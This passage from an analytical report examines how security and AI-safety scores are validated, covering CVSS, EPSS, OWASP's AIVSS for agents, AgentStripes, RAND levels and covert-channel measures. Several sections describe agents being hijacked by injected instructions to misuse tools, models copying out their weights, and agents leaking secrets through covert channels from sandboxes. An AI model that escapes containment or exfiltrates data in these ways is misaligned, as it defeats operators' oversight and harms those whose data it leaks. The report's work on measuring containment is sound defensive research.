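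A voting procedure merged the twelve orderings into one, which sorted the 66 combinations into 16 groups of equal severity. Mell and colleagues then searched for scores that respected this merged ordering while staying as close as possible to the official ones. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average. When they minimised the largest gap instead of the average, that gap was 0.40 points. Only one combination was officially in the wrong band, with a score of 6.8 where the experts' ordering implied about 7.2.

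This is good evidence that the formula, though it looks odd, reproduces its maintainers' collective ranking of common vulnerabilities. It doesn't show that the distances between scores mean anything, because the experts supplied only an order and a rough sense of which gaps were large. Mell and colleagues accept this limit and say the arithmetic is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank. The comparison scores were also fitted to the official ones, which keeps the reported differences between the two small. Mell and colleagues didn't test a simpler rule, so a plain points system might have matched the experts just as well.

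The merged ordering also hides considerable disagreement among the experts. On average, two experts gave inconsistent answers for 22.5% of pairs and ranked 14.4% of pairs in opposite order. One expert did the whole exercise twice and was inconsistent with their earlier answers on 27.9% of pairs.

This strong result is compatible with the poor one from Wunder and colleagues, because a formula can score combinations of categories sensibly even when raters can't agree on which categories apply. The twelve experts received ready-made combinations, while the survey participants had to choose the categories for a described flaw.

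### Do attackers exploit the vulnerabilities that score highly?

The experts could all be wrong about what attackers do. Checking this requires data on attacks, and for a long time security researchers seldom did it. In *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed work on quantifying security from 1981 to 2008 and classified the methods by what they tried to quantify, what they assumed and how their inventors had validated them. The review found that the validity of most methods was still unclear, because hardly anyone had compared them with data from systems in use.

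Verendel also criticised assumptions that researchers had borrowed from other fields, such as economics and reliability theory, without much evidence that they held for security. A computer system may fail sooner once somebody learns where it is weak, which isn't true of a worn bearing. Verendel used "weak hypothesis" to describe the state of the evidence, and did not argue that measuring security is impossible.

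In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones that had no known attacks, to see whether the exploited ones were more likely to have high CVSS scores. Researchers in the 1950s used the same method to link smoking to lung cancer, comparing patients who had cancer with similar people who didn't. Allodi and Massacci concluded that fixing a vulnerability just because its score was high was equivalent to choosing at random. A published demonstration of the attack was a significantly better guide, and the best guide was whether criminals were selling a tool that used the flaw.

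That study used CVSS version 2. CVSS does only slightly better in later data from work on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes. EPSS estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given vulnerability in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on past vulnerabilities to identify which features, such as the type of flaw, the software's maker and the availability of attack code, tended to come before attacks detected by security companies' sensors.

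In one comparison, FIRST took the scores of 139,473 vulnerabilities on 1 October 2023 and checked which ones attackers exploited during the rest of the month. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them.

| | Fix everything with CVSS 7.0 or more | Fix everything with EPSS 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities to fix | 80,024 | 3,735 |
| Of these, exploited that month | 3,166 | 2,435 |
| Share of the fixes that were for exploited flaws | 4.0% | 65.2% |
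| Share of all exploited flaws covered | 82.2% | 63.2% |

On these figures, CVSS did better than chance. Attackers exploited about 4.0% of the vulnerabilities that scored 7.0 or more, roughly three times the rate of about 1.2% for those that scored less. But fixing everything that scored 7.0 or more would have covered more than half of all vulnerabilities, and 96% of those fixes would have been for flaws that nobody was seen exploiting that month. Using EPSS would have required less than a twentieth as many fixes, although at its threshold here it missed more of the exploited flaws.

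EPSS is easier to test than CVSS because its output is a probability. If its forecasts are well calibrated, attackers will exploit about 10% of the vulnerabilities with a forecast of 10%, and anyone with the data can check this. A severity score of 7.5 can't be tested in a comparable way. FIRST has also been able to replace weaker EPSS models with better ones. Version 3, from 2023, did 82% better than its predecessor on a standard measure of forecasting performance, and version 4 followed in March 2025.

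EPSS learns from sensor reports, and sensors don't detect every attack, so its forecasts will have the same gaps. It also estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited somewhere in the world, not the chance that a particular company will be attacked or how much damage an attack would do. An organisation still has to assess those itself.

### Better rankings, or no numbers at all?

FIRST responded differently to complaints about the CVSS formula itself. For version 4.0, released in 2023, it sorted about 15 million possible combinations of categories into 270 groups. Experts compared representative combinations from the groups, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts also set the boundaries between severity bands, such as the one between Low and Medium. FIRST then spread the groups in each band across that band's range of scores and used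 interpolation to separate combinations within a group.

This removes the objection about multiplying ordinal categories, since the experts' ordering now largely replaces the equation. The result is still a number with one decimal place, which can lead people to subtract and average scores. Those decimals mean even less than before, because the gap between two scores depends partly on how many groups have to fit into the band. Version 4.0 also handles missing context differently. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, a score without threat or environmental information assumes the worst case for both. That is cautious, but an organisation that never fills in those metrics will get a long list of urgent problems.

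CERT/CC replaced scores with a set of decision trees called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), described in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021). An organisation deciding when to install a fix answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, and how an attack would affect safety and the organisation's work. Each path through the tree ends in an action, from deferring the fix to installing it immediately. Software makers have a different tree because they face a different decision.

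Such a tree can be written out as a table with one row for each combination of answers, typically 30 to 100 in all. It works the same way as a committee's table of judgements for containment levels, and is kept small enough for people to fill in and argue about.

According to CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, numbers are more useful when data are available and the people involved agree on how to measure, but vulnerability management doesn't meet either condition yet. EPSS is a partial counterexample, at least for predicting whether someone will exploit a flaw.

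CVSS's 0.5-point tolerance is the furthest that a hand-rated vulnerability may fall outside its intended band. It does not measure the accuracy of scores in general, and Mell and colleagues explicitly warn against reading it that way. This weakens one of CERT/CC's arguments, which treats scores as accurate to within 0.5 points and concludes that a score of 8.9 is really 60% High and 40% Critical.

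Decision trees don't solve the reliability problem either, since raters must still choose categories. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of Draft Trees* describes a pilot test of agreement in which all the raters had the same information about each scenario. This was a sensible way to test the definitions, but in practice analysts also have to find the information. CERT/CC had noticed in informal tests that many disagreements started at that step. Spring and colleagues call their trees hypotheses that need empirical testing before anyone can consider them fit for use.

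### Old scores and attacks on language models

For *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) collected 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, the theft of a model by querying it, and the poisoning of training data. Three language models scored every attack with CVSS, SSVC and two other schemes, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. The two researchers then averaged the scores and reviewed the models' reasoning.

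The scores varied little between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that many of the factors, especially the fixed categories in CVSS, poorly fit attacks that change a model's behaviour without breaking into a computer. This is plausible, since a jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its restrictions, has no obvious value for "availability" or "scope".

However, the study's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. The scores could be similar because the schemes can't distinguish the attacks or because the attacks are about equally severe, and the study has no independent measure of harm to show which. Averaging three raters' answers also tends to reduce variation.

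The two researchers checked the language models' scoring on nine older vulnerabilities. The models matched all the official CVSS categories for seven of them but all the SSVC categories for only one. The CVSS scores for these flaws had been public for years, so the models may have reproduced them from training data. Designers of AI scores still build on CVSS. AIVSS, for example, adapts it to AI agents.

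### What carries over to containment ratings

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* has some advantages over CVSS. It publishes seven separate scores, while CVSS publishes one total, and this preserves the part of CVSS that users seem to value most. Raters also have to identify which mechanism enforces a limit, which engineers can often settle by inspecting the product. But whether the operator can loosen that limit during the session is more open to interpretation, and so is the choice of which configuration to rate. The confusion over scope in CVSS suggests that questions about boundaries are hard even for professionals who answer them every week.

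A reliability study would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could have several dozen raters score the same few products, compare the fingerprints layer by layer, and have the same people score the products again some months later. If a third of the raters gave gVisor a 2 for compute isolation and the rest gave it a 3, a one-point difference between two products on that layer would mean little.

The NIST method could also be applied to agent environments. Experts could compare pairs of environments under one stated threat model, without seeing any scores. Each expert would need at most 99 comparisons to sort the taxonomy's 26 products, and the merged ordering could be used to check any proposed formula for an overall score. Wide disagreement among the experts would be worth knowing about before anyone published an overall score. As with CVSS, a close match would show only that the formula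 agreed with the experts.

Testing containment ratings against events, as EPSS does for vulnerabilities, is much harder. EPSS works because a vulnerability is the same flaw wherever the affected software runs. Each vulnerability has a public identifier, sensors around the world can detect attempts to exploit it, and thousands of cases accumulate each month. An agent environment is usually particular to one operator. Two companies that both use E2B may have different containment if one allows open internet access and the other allows connections to only three addresses.

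Containment also lacks the data needed to calculate failure rates. When a laboratory reports that an agent reached something it shouldn't have, outsiders learn of one failure, but they don't learn how many similar environments ran that month without one, or how often the agents in them tried anything that would have tested the limits. Without those figures, nobody can say whether environments that score 4 fail less often than environments that score 2, or by how much. Agents change too, so a failure rate from last year's models may be a poor guide to this year's.

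Existing data covers part of an environment. Isolation engines and kernels are ordinary software, so their published vulnerabilities receive CVSS scores and EPSS forecasts, which can help an operator decide which patch to install first. But the 11 engine vulnerabilities that Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted are far too few to train a separate model. EPSS also forecasts attacks by anyone, anywhere, whereas an operator wants to know about the agent already inside the sandbox. An equivalent of EPSS for containment would need operators to report their configurations, hours of use and failures in a common format, including for months when nothing failed.

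## What do numerical scores for AI safety measure?

Nobody has yet collected the failure data needed to calibrate a containment score, but several groups publish scores and levels for AI safety. One system rates flaws in agents, another rates companies' written safety policies, and others rate how well developers have built an agent or set levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand. A high score can therefore mean a dangerous flaw, a specific policy or a well-built agent.

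### AIVSS, a severity score for agents

OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security, has extended CVSS to AI agents in a scoring system called AIVSS. The project's lead, Huang (2026), announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

AIVSS is based on the idea that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent than in a passive program. A database flaw in a reporting tool may let an attacker read the data, whereas an agent with the same flaw might read the data, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor. AIVSS therefore starts from a flaw's CVSS version 4.0 score and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do. To calculate the uplift, an assessor rates ten factors as none (0), partial (0.5) or full (1).

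| Factor | None: 0 | Partial: 0.5 | Full: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can write, within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language drives actions |
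| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses a few narrow signals | Broad signals drive decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching | Takes on roles as it runs |
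| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in complex groups |
| Self-modification | Fixed | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools, or write and run code |

The sum of the ten ratings goes into this formula:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default because attacks on agents often need only ordinary language and AI can quickly turn a demonstration into a real attack. The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or absent mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation, and 0.67 for strong mitigation.

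In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker sends instructions to an internet-facing agent, which then uses its code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4, the factors add up to 9.0, and there is no mitigation:

- Uplift: (10 − 9.4) × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.524
- AIVSS: 9.4 + 0.524 = 9.924, which rounds to 9.9

The uplift is much larger when the CVSS score is low. In another example, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1 (Low), but the factors total 6.5, so the uplift is 4.98 and the final score is 7.1 (High). OWASP concludes that in such cases operators should restrict the agent instead of focusing on the technical flaw. This advice is sensible, but the formula would give even a flaw with no technical impact (a CVSS score of 0) a score of 9.7 (Critical) in an agent with all ten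 factors at their maximum.

The uplift also narrows the range of scores. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, spread over all four severity bands. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven in the Critical band and three in the High band. OWASP deliberately used serious scenarios with no mitigation, so scores for real findings should vary more. Still, a team fixing these ten flaws would learn less about where to start from the AIVSS bands than from the CVSS bands.

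### Ordinal scores from an average

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal and tells users, "Do not average scores across findings." It advises them to compare severity bands and ignore small differences within a band. For example, users should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent but act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from Medium to High.

But the formula breaks the same rule by averaging ten ratings of none, partial or full, which are ordered categories. It then multiplies this average by the gap between 10 and the CVSS score, which is also ordinal.

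Changing the labels can change the ranking, as it can with the totals of sandbox scores. Suppose two agents, A and B, each have a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

| | Ratings of the ten factors | AIVSS if partial = 0.5 | AIVSS if partial = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Ten partial | 7.4 (High) | 6.5 (Medium) |
| Agent B | Four full, six none | 6.9 (Medium) | 6.9 (Medium) |

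A's flaw is more urgent than B's under the official labels, which count a partial factor as half of a full one. The order reverses if a partial factor is worth less than 0.4. OWASP describes a partial factor as "constrained or limited", which doesn't establish that it is worth half. Comparing severity bands doesn't help, because the lower label also moves A's flaw from High to Medium.

The published examples are less sensitive, mainly because the uplift reverses the order of only one of their 45 pairs, although OWASP says that it can significantly reshuffle findings. In that pair, a failure that cascades through several agents has a lower CVSS score than an impersonation attack (7.1 against 7.4) but a slightly higher AIVSS score (9.4 against 9.3). If "partial" were worth 0.3, the AIVSS scores would be 9.1 and 9.2, which would restore the CVSS order.

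Small disagreements between assessors could matter more. If an assessor rated just one of B's factors partial instead of none, B's flaw would rise to 7.2 and become High. Such disagreements seem likely, since even OWASP's own example of tool misuse is hard to reconcile with the rubric. Under the rubric, an agent that can generate or run code scores 1 for self-modification. The agent in the example has tools for both, but OWASP gives it 0.5, reasoning that it doesn't run code that modifies itself. Another assessor could reasonably choose 1. OWASP publishes the ratings behind each example, so readers can check them, but it gives no figures on how often independent assessors agree.

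The formula might still rank flaws much as experts would, as the CVSS equation does for common vulnerabilities. The CVSS finding is based on paired comparisons, while OWASP's evidence is looser: a December 2025 survey of contributors on the relative severity of its ten risk categories. They ranked access control violations highest, followed closely by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. Goal manipulation has the lowest score of the ten worked examples, but that example describes a mild case and the survey asked about the whole category, so the survey neither supports nor refutes the formula.

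OWASP calls the survey "an external validation signal", although the respondents were contributors to the project. It reports that the average ratings of the ten risks covered only 31% of the available range, and takes this as support for a score with many factors. But averages can also be close together because respondents disagree or can't easily tell the risks apart.

### Where containment enters the score

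AIVSS rates flaws, not environments, so containment affects the score only indirectly. An agent that acts on its own only inside a sandbox gets 0.5 for autonomy instead of 1, and tight limits on its tools also lower the score. An assessor might also count the same limits as mitigation and so credit one sandbox twice.

The two routes have very different effects. In the tool-misuse example, reducing all ten factors to zero would lower the score from 9.9 to 9.4. Judging the mitigation to be strong would lower it to 6.6:

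(9.4 + 0.524) × 0.67 = 6.649

This lowers the finding from Critical to Medium and puts it well below its CVSS score, even though OWASP calls that score the "baseline risk floor". No finding with strong mitigation can score above 6.7, so none can be High or Critical. With partial mitigation, the highest possible score is 8.3, which rules out Critical.

The choice among three categories can therefore matter more than the rest of the assessment. OWASP tries to prevent generous ratings by making 1.0 the default. To earn 0.67, mitigations must be effective, validated and consistently enforceable under real operating conditions. This standard is demanding, but it covers every kind of protection at once. An environment with an excellent microVM and freely readable keys might have strong mitigation against an escape to the host and almost none against data theft, so an assessor would have to judge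 the mitigation separately for each flaw.

OWASP says it set a minimum because no mitigation can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour, but the value of 0.67 is provisional. The project's designers agreed on it among themselves, and OWASP plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Until then, the score isn't evidence that strong mitigation removes a third of the risk.

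### Reasons for publishing a number anyway

OWASP's AIVSS produces a single score for practical reasons. The score runs from 0 to 10 with the same severity bands as CVSS, so it fits into the process organisations already use to sort software flaws, though OWASP warns against comparing AIVSS and CVSS scores directly. A company can enter the score in its risk register alongside other risks, and a committee can use it to decide how closely to review an agent before release. Following an agreed procedure also makes assessors consider things they might otherwise forget, such as whether an agent keeps its memory between sessions.

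These are good reasons to have a common rubric, but the case for the total is weaker because much of the useful information is in the ten individual ratings. An operator can use those ratings to decide whether to restrict the agent's tools, shorten its memory or require more approvals, but can't make these decisions from a score of 7.1 alone. OWASP is also working on decision trees that would turn the severity bands into actions suited to a particular organisation, in the style of SSVC, CERT/CC's alternative to CVSS.

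A number can also put pressure on companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that public scores may encourage AI companies to improve by affecting their reputations, and that a numerical baseline lets outsiders see whether standards rise or fall over time. A score could do this without being a measurement in the strict sense, as long as it rises when companies do something worthwhile.

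### Percentages for written commitments

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, which are public documents describing how each company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

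The scores measure companies' written commitments. Stelling and colleagues state that these may not reflect what companies do, and that their assessment covered whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company could have excellent security and describe it badly, or the reverse. The scores are still useful because the documents have legal uses. California's SB 53, for example, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so it matters how specific the commitments are.

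The study uses "containment measures" to mean information security that prevents someone from stealing a model, or the model from copying itself out. This is narrower than what people who rate sandboxes mean by the term. A score on this point rates what a company has promised about protecting its models, so it isn't evidence about the environment in which a customer's coding agent runs.

The researchers published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Anyone can use the quotations and reasoning to check or dispute a particular score, but these alone don't show how often independent scorers would reach the same result.

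The researchers calculate that a company adopting all the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54%, "triple the current median". It would have three times the points, but its commitments would be three times as strong only if the scores and weights measured amounts of strength. The overall ranking also depends on the weights, because companies rank differently on different criteria. Cohere came last overall, for example, but scored 25% on having an executive risk officer, where the median company scored 0%.

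Comparisons on a single criterion are more reliable. If a company revises its framework to replace a firm commitment with a promise to "consider" acting, anyone can compare the two versions without deciding how to weight that criterion against the other 64. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments in this way without clearly explaining why.

### Levels with minimum requirements

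*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) scores the agent itself. It gives each release of an agent a level from 0 to 7 "stripes", based on how well the release is built and how strong the evidence for that is. It rates each of 40 capabilities from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). These include protecting secrets, limiting how long a run can continue and keeping generated code off the host machine.

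The rating is separate from the evidence for it. Evidence can come from documentation, code, the developer's own test runs or independent testing, and stronger evidence earns more credit. This separation would help containment ratings too, since a sandbox that its maker merely describes as strong can currently receive the same score as one that outsiders have tested.

AgentStripes does calculate a weighted sum, but it limits the result with three gates:

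- A release stays at 0 stripes if it fails any of four basic requirements, such as keeping secrets out of its published code.
- It can't get more than 1 stripe if it falls below "adequate" on any of six safety capabilities. One of these, for agents that run code, is executing that code in a sandbox or container.
- It can't get more than 2 stripes unless test runs have demonstrated the main safety behaviours, and the top level requires independent testing.

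A gate works like the minimum rule for combining layers, so good documentation can't make up for an agent running generated code directly on the host. Gates also depend only on the order of the ratings, so relabelling "adequate" from 2 to 5 wouldn't change which releases pass.

Naik and colleagues applied the system to 30 public agent projects, using only their code and documentation, so none could get more than 2 stripes. They then randomly varied the weights, evidence credits and other disputable settings 2,000 times. The number of stripes earned by the weighted sum changed for 9 of the 30 projects in a typical run, but because of the gates, the final level never changed for more than one project in any run.

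The gates' thresholds are also disputable. When the researchers varied those as well, the final level changed for 10 projects in a typical run. Lowering the safety requirement from "adequate" to "basic" would change 13 of the 30 levels. A disputable threshold is still better than a hidden weight, because it's much easier to argue sensibly about whether an agent needs adequate isolation than about whether "partial" is worth 0.5 or 0.3.

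### Do the AI raters agree?

AgentStripes uses language models as raters, and Naik and colleagues tested how consistent they were. Three instances of Anthropic's Claude rated each project from a file of extracts of up to 90,000 characters. A new panel of three rated the same extracts and gave 27 of the 30 projects the same level. In another comparison, both the panel and most of the extracts changed, and only 11 of 22 projects received the same level, which was no better than chance.

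This problem was not visible in the individual ratings, for which the standard coefficient of agreement was still high, at 0.81, even in the comparison with changed extracts. The coefficient covers only capabilities that both panels rated, and a panel could decline to rate something if the relevant file was missing from its extracts. A missing rating on a gate can leave the whole level undecided, as happened for 12 of the 30 projects, which received a range instead of a definite level. Whenever a gate rating was missing, the material the raters wanted was in the project but not in the extracts.

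A reliability study of containment ratings should therefore let raters gather their own information, or deliberately vary what they see.

The raters agreed closely on which agents failed to run generated code in a sandbox or container, with an agreement of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.42 on which agents failed to keep untrusted text separate from instructions. It may be easier to recognise a sandbox in code than to judge a defence against prompt injection, which would be encouraging for attempts to rate compute isolation.

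Agreement among copies of the same kind of model doesn't show that the ratings are right, since the copies may all make the same mistake. Naik and colleagues used no human raters. Their software confirmed that 99% of the passages the main panel quoted existed in the projects' files, but nobody has checked whether those passages supported the ratings.

The researchers intend the levels to help developers improve an agent and to show adopters which safeguards are visible. They rule out using a level to accept an agent for deployment, certify it, rank it publicly or predict incidents, because they have no evidence that levels are valid for these purposes. Even informal comparisons need care, because projects whose capabilities the raters could assess more fully also tended to score higher. A low score may therefore partly reflect what the raters could see.

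### Levels defined by the attacker

The US research organisation RAND has set out five security levels for protecting the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. It defines each level by the class of attacker a system should withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5.

Defining levels by the class of attacker a system withstands gives the numbers a clearer meaning than a list of mechanisms can. If attackers in each class can do everything those in lower classes can, a system that withstands class 4 also withstands class 3, so the levels have a real order. An operator can also compare a level directly with a threat. Level 2 is too low for an operator who expects class 3 attackers, whereas they can't tell from "kernel-enforced" which attackers the limit will stop. The distances between levels still aren't meaningful.

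It is hard to establish that a system has reached a level. The definition describes an outcome, but assessors usually have to infer that outcome from the system's design, because few organisations can arrange a realistic attack by a leading state. Assessors who agree on what level 4 means could therefore still disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

A similar scale for agent environments would have to treat the agent as a possible attacker. Agents may be hard to sort into classes, because one might be better than another at finding software flaws but worse at working unnoticed. Their abilities also change with each new model. If an operator installs a more capable model, an unchanged container could drop a level on an attacker-based scale while keeping its score of 2 for compute isolation in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*.

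## Does containment have a natural unit?

Levels defined by the attacker can be ranked but have no unit. Bits, minutes and dollars each have a unit and a true zero, so "twice as strong" would have a meaning if containment were measured in one of them, provided the quantity tracks strength. People have tried all three and have also counted the interfaces through which an attacker can reach a system.

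### Bits per second

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a situation much like that of an agent in a sandbox. A customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to its owner. The program might use an obvious route, such as a file that the owner can open later. It might also use something that wasn't built for communication, which Lampson called a covert channel. For example, the program could vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program could read a message from the changing load.

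Cutting the program off from every other program would solve the problem, but Lampson considered this quite impractical. Blocking the covert channels individually can take a lot of resources. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channels can carry, which takes fewer resources.

Claude Shannon's theory of information supplies the quantity to limit. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a message X is

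H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 256 bits for a random 256-bit key. After seeing the channel's output Y, a receiver still has some uncertainty H(X|Y), and noise increases it. The capacity of the channel is

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T),

where E(T) is the average time a signal takes, and the maximum is over all the ways the sender could mix the available signals. It is the highest rate at which the sender can get information through reliably.

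Two independent channels used in parallel carry the sum of what each carries, so capacities add as lengths do. Capacity measures the weakness of containment, so a lower number is better. "Half the capacity" has a definite meaning, which is that a long file takes twice as long to leak.

Lowering a covert channel's capacity usually has a drawback. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) analyse a database in which an update goes through only if every user's copy accepts it. A malicious program with access to secrets can signal to an outsider by accepting or refusing updates. The system can obscure the signal by making copies refuse at random. By their formulas, with 15 users and each copy refusing 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but honest users then need nearly five attempts, on average, to make one change.

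### How slow is slow enough?

The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, set thresholds for covert channels in bits per second. A rate above 100 counted as fast, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate, and a rate below 1 was acceptable in most settings. Systems were also supposed to be able to log the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second.

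How much protection such a limit gives depends on the size of what it protects.

| What leaks | Size | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 10,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 second | Instant |
| A 256-bit key | 256 bits | About 4 minutes | 0.03 seconds |
| A small satellite image | 2.1 million bits | 24 days | 3.5 minutes |
| A 100-gigabyte file | 800 billion bits | About 25,000 years | 2.5 years |

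A limit of 1 bit per second is enough to protect the large file but does almost nothing to protect the key. Anthropic relied on this difference in May 2025, when it announced limits on outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its models' weights, which are very large files. The same kind of limit would do little to protect a password on the same machine.

*Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* (1993), the US government's handbook on the subject, says the lower two thresholds are "not justified based on any specific policy". In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second. A spy could extract about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and would probably show up in the logs, so the handbook treats the threat as negligible. In another, a system generates 64-bit keys that stay in use for an eight-hour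 session. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the handbook suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second. The two acceptable rates differ by a factor of five million.

Even the first case assumes that all images are worth about the same. If a single image showed something a government badly wanted to hide, three and a half minutes would be enough.

### Short messages

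Moskowitz and Kang object to capacity itself, because it describes what happens to very long messages. They imagine a channel without noise that takes 1 tick of the clock to send the first bit, 2 ticks for the second, 4 for the third, and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is the limit of

n / (2ⁿ − 1)

as n grows, which is zero. Yet the channel delivers 4 bits perfectly in 15 ticks. Another channel might send 100 bits in the first tick and nothing but noise afterwards. It too has a capacity of zero, and it has already leaked a good password.

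They propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity to specify whether a message of a given length could get out within a given time and with a given accuracy. This is more useful than capacity for most agent environments, where the obvious things to steal are short secrets such as keys and passwords. However, the criterion doesn't set the length, time or accuracy, so someone who knows the secrets has to choose them.

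Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, go further and reject even slow channels for most systems that hold classified data, because slowing a leak only delays the compromise. A noisy channel that leaks a millionth of a bit per second can still leak the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days. They allow exceptions, such as secrets that expire before they could leak and data whose price is too low to make stealing it worthwhile. A cloud key that stops working after ten minutes falls under the first exception, so an operator may be able to make an existing limit on the channel adequate by shortening the secret's lifetime.

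*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* similarly divides systems into those that fail once a small fixed amount of information gets out and those that fail only if information flows out continuously at a high enough rate. Bits per second is a suitable unit for the second kind. An environment that holds both a key and a large private dataset belongs to both kinds, so no single rate describes how well it protects its contents.

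### What the secret is worth

Researchers in quantitative information flow measure how much a program's visible behaviour reveals about the secrets it handles. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith showed that the average number of bits revealed can be a poor guide to how dangerous a leak is. A version of his example uses a random 256-bit key and two flaws. Flaw A reveals the whole key if its last three bits are all 0, which is true of one key in eight. Otherwise it reveals only that those bits aren't all 0. Flaw B always reveals only the last 33 bits.

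| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Average information leaked | 32.2 bits | 33 bits |
| Chance of guessing the whole key in one try | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2²²³ |
| Chance of guessing the last 33 bits in one try | 1 in 8 | Certain |

B is slightly worse by Shannon's measure. But if a thief needs the whole key, A is disastrous and B is practically harmless. B would be worse if the secret were a record that ended in a phone number and only the number mattered.

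Mário Alvim and colleagues built this choice into a measure called g-leakage in 2012. It starts with a gain function g(w, x), which states what the guess w is worth to the attacker when the secret is x. Before any leak, the attacker's best guess has the expected value

V = max over w of Σₓ P(x) g(w, x).

After the leak, the attacker can choose a different best guess for each output y, so the expected value becomes

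V′ = Σ_y max over w of Σₓ P(x) P(y|x) g(w, x).

The g-leakage is log₂(V′/V). If only the whole key has value, flaw A leaks 253 bits and flaw B leaks 33. If only the last 33 bits have value, A leaks 30 and B leaks 33. Under other gain functions, the attacker can get credit for near misses or have several tries.

This answers most of the objections to capacity, but it requires a separate number for every secret and every kind of attacker. Annabelle McIver and colleagues proved in 2014 that one leak is at least as bad as another, for every gain function and every prior belief the attacker might hold, exactly when someone could produce the second leak's output by processing the output of the first. Neither flaw A nor flaw B meets this condition relative to the other. The ordering that holds for all gain functions and prior beliefs is therefore only partial, like the ordering of environments by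 which attacks defeat them.

The calculation also requires the probability of each output given each possible secret. A researcher can work out these probabilities for a short program, but can hardly do so for an agent with a shell, a browser and a few dozen tools.

Any measure in bits has two further limits. First, an agent with an open internet connection doesn't need a covert channel and can leak data at the connection's full speed. Second, containment also covers what an agent can change, and very short messages can do great damage. For example, an agent could send a command to delete a photo album through a channel too slow to leak the album itself.

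### Minutes

The American testing company UL rates safes by how long they resist attack. A TL-30 safe has withstood skilled testers with specified hand and power tools for 30 minutes, counting only the time they spend working on the safe. An owner whose guards arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm can compare that time directly with the rating, but no one can do the same with a score of 3 for compute isolation.

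How long a safe resists attack depends on the tools, though. A TRTL-30 safe has also resisted attack for 30 minutes, but its testers could use cutting torches as well, so it is the stronger safe. The rating works because testers use a set list of tools that changes slowly, and because cutting open one safe doesn't open every other safe of the same model.

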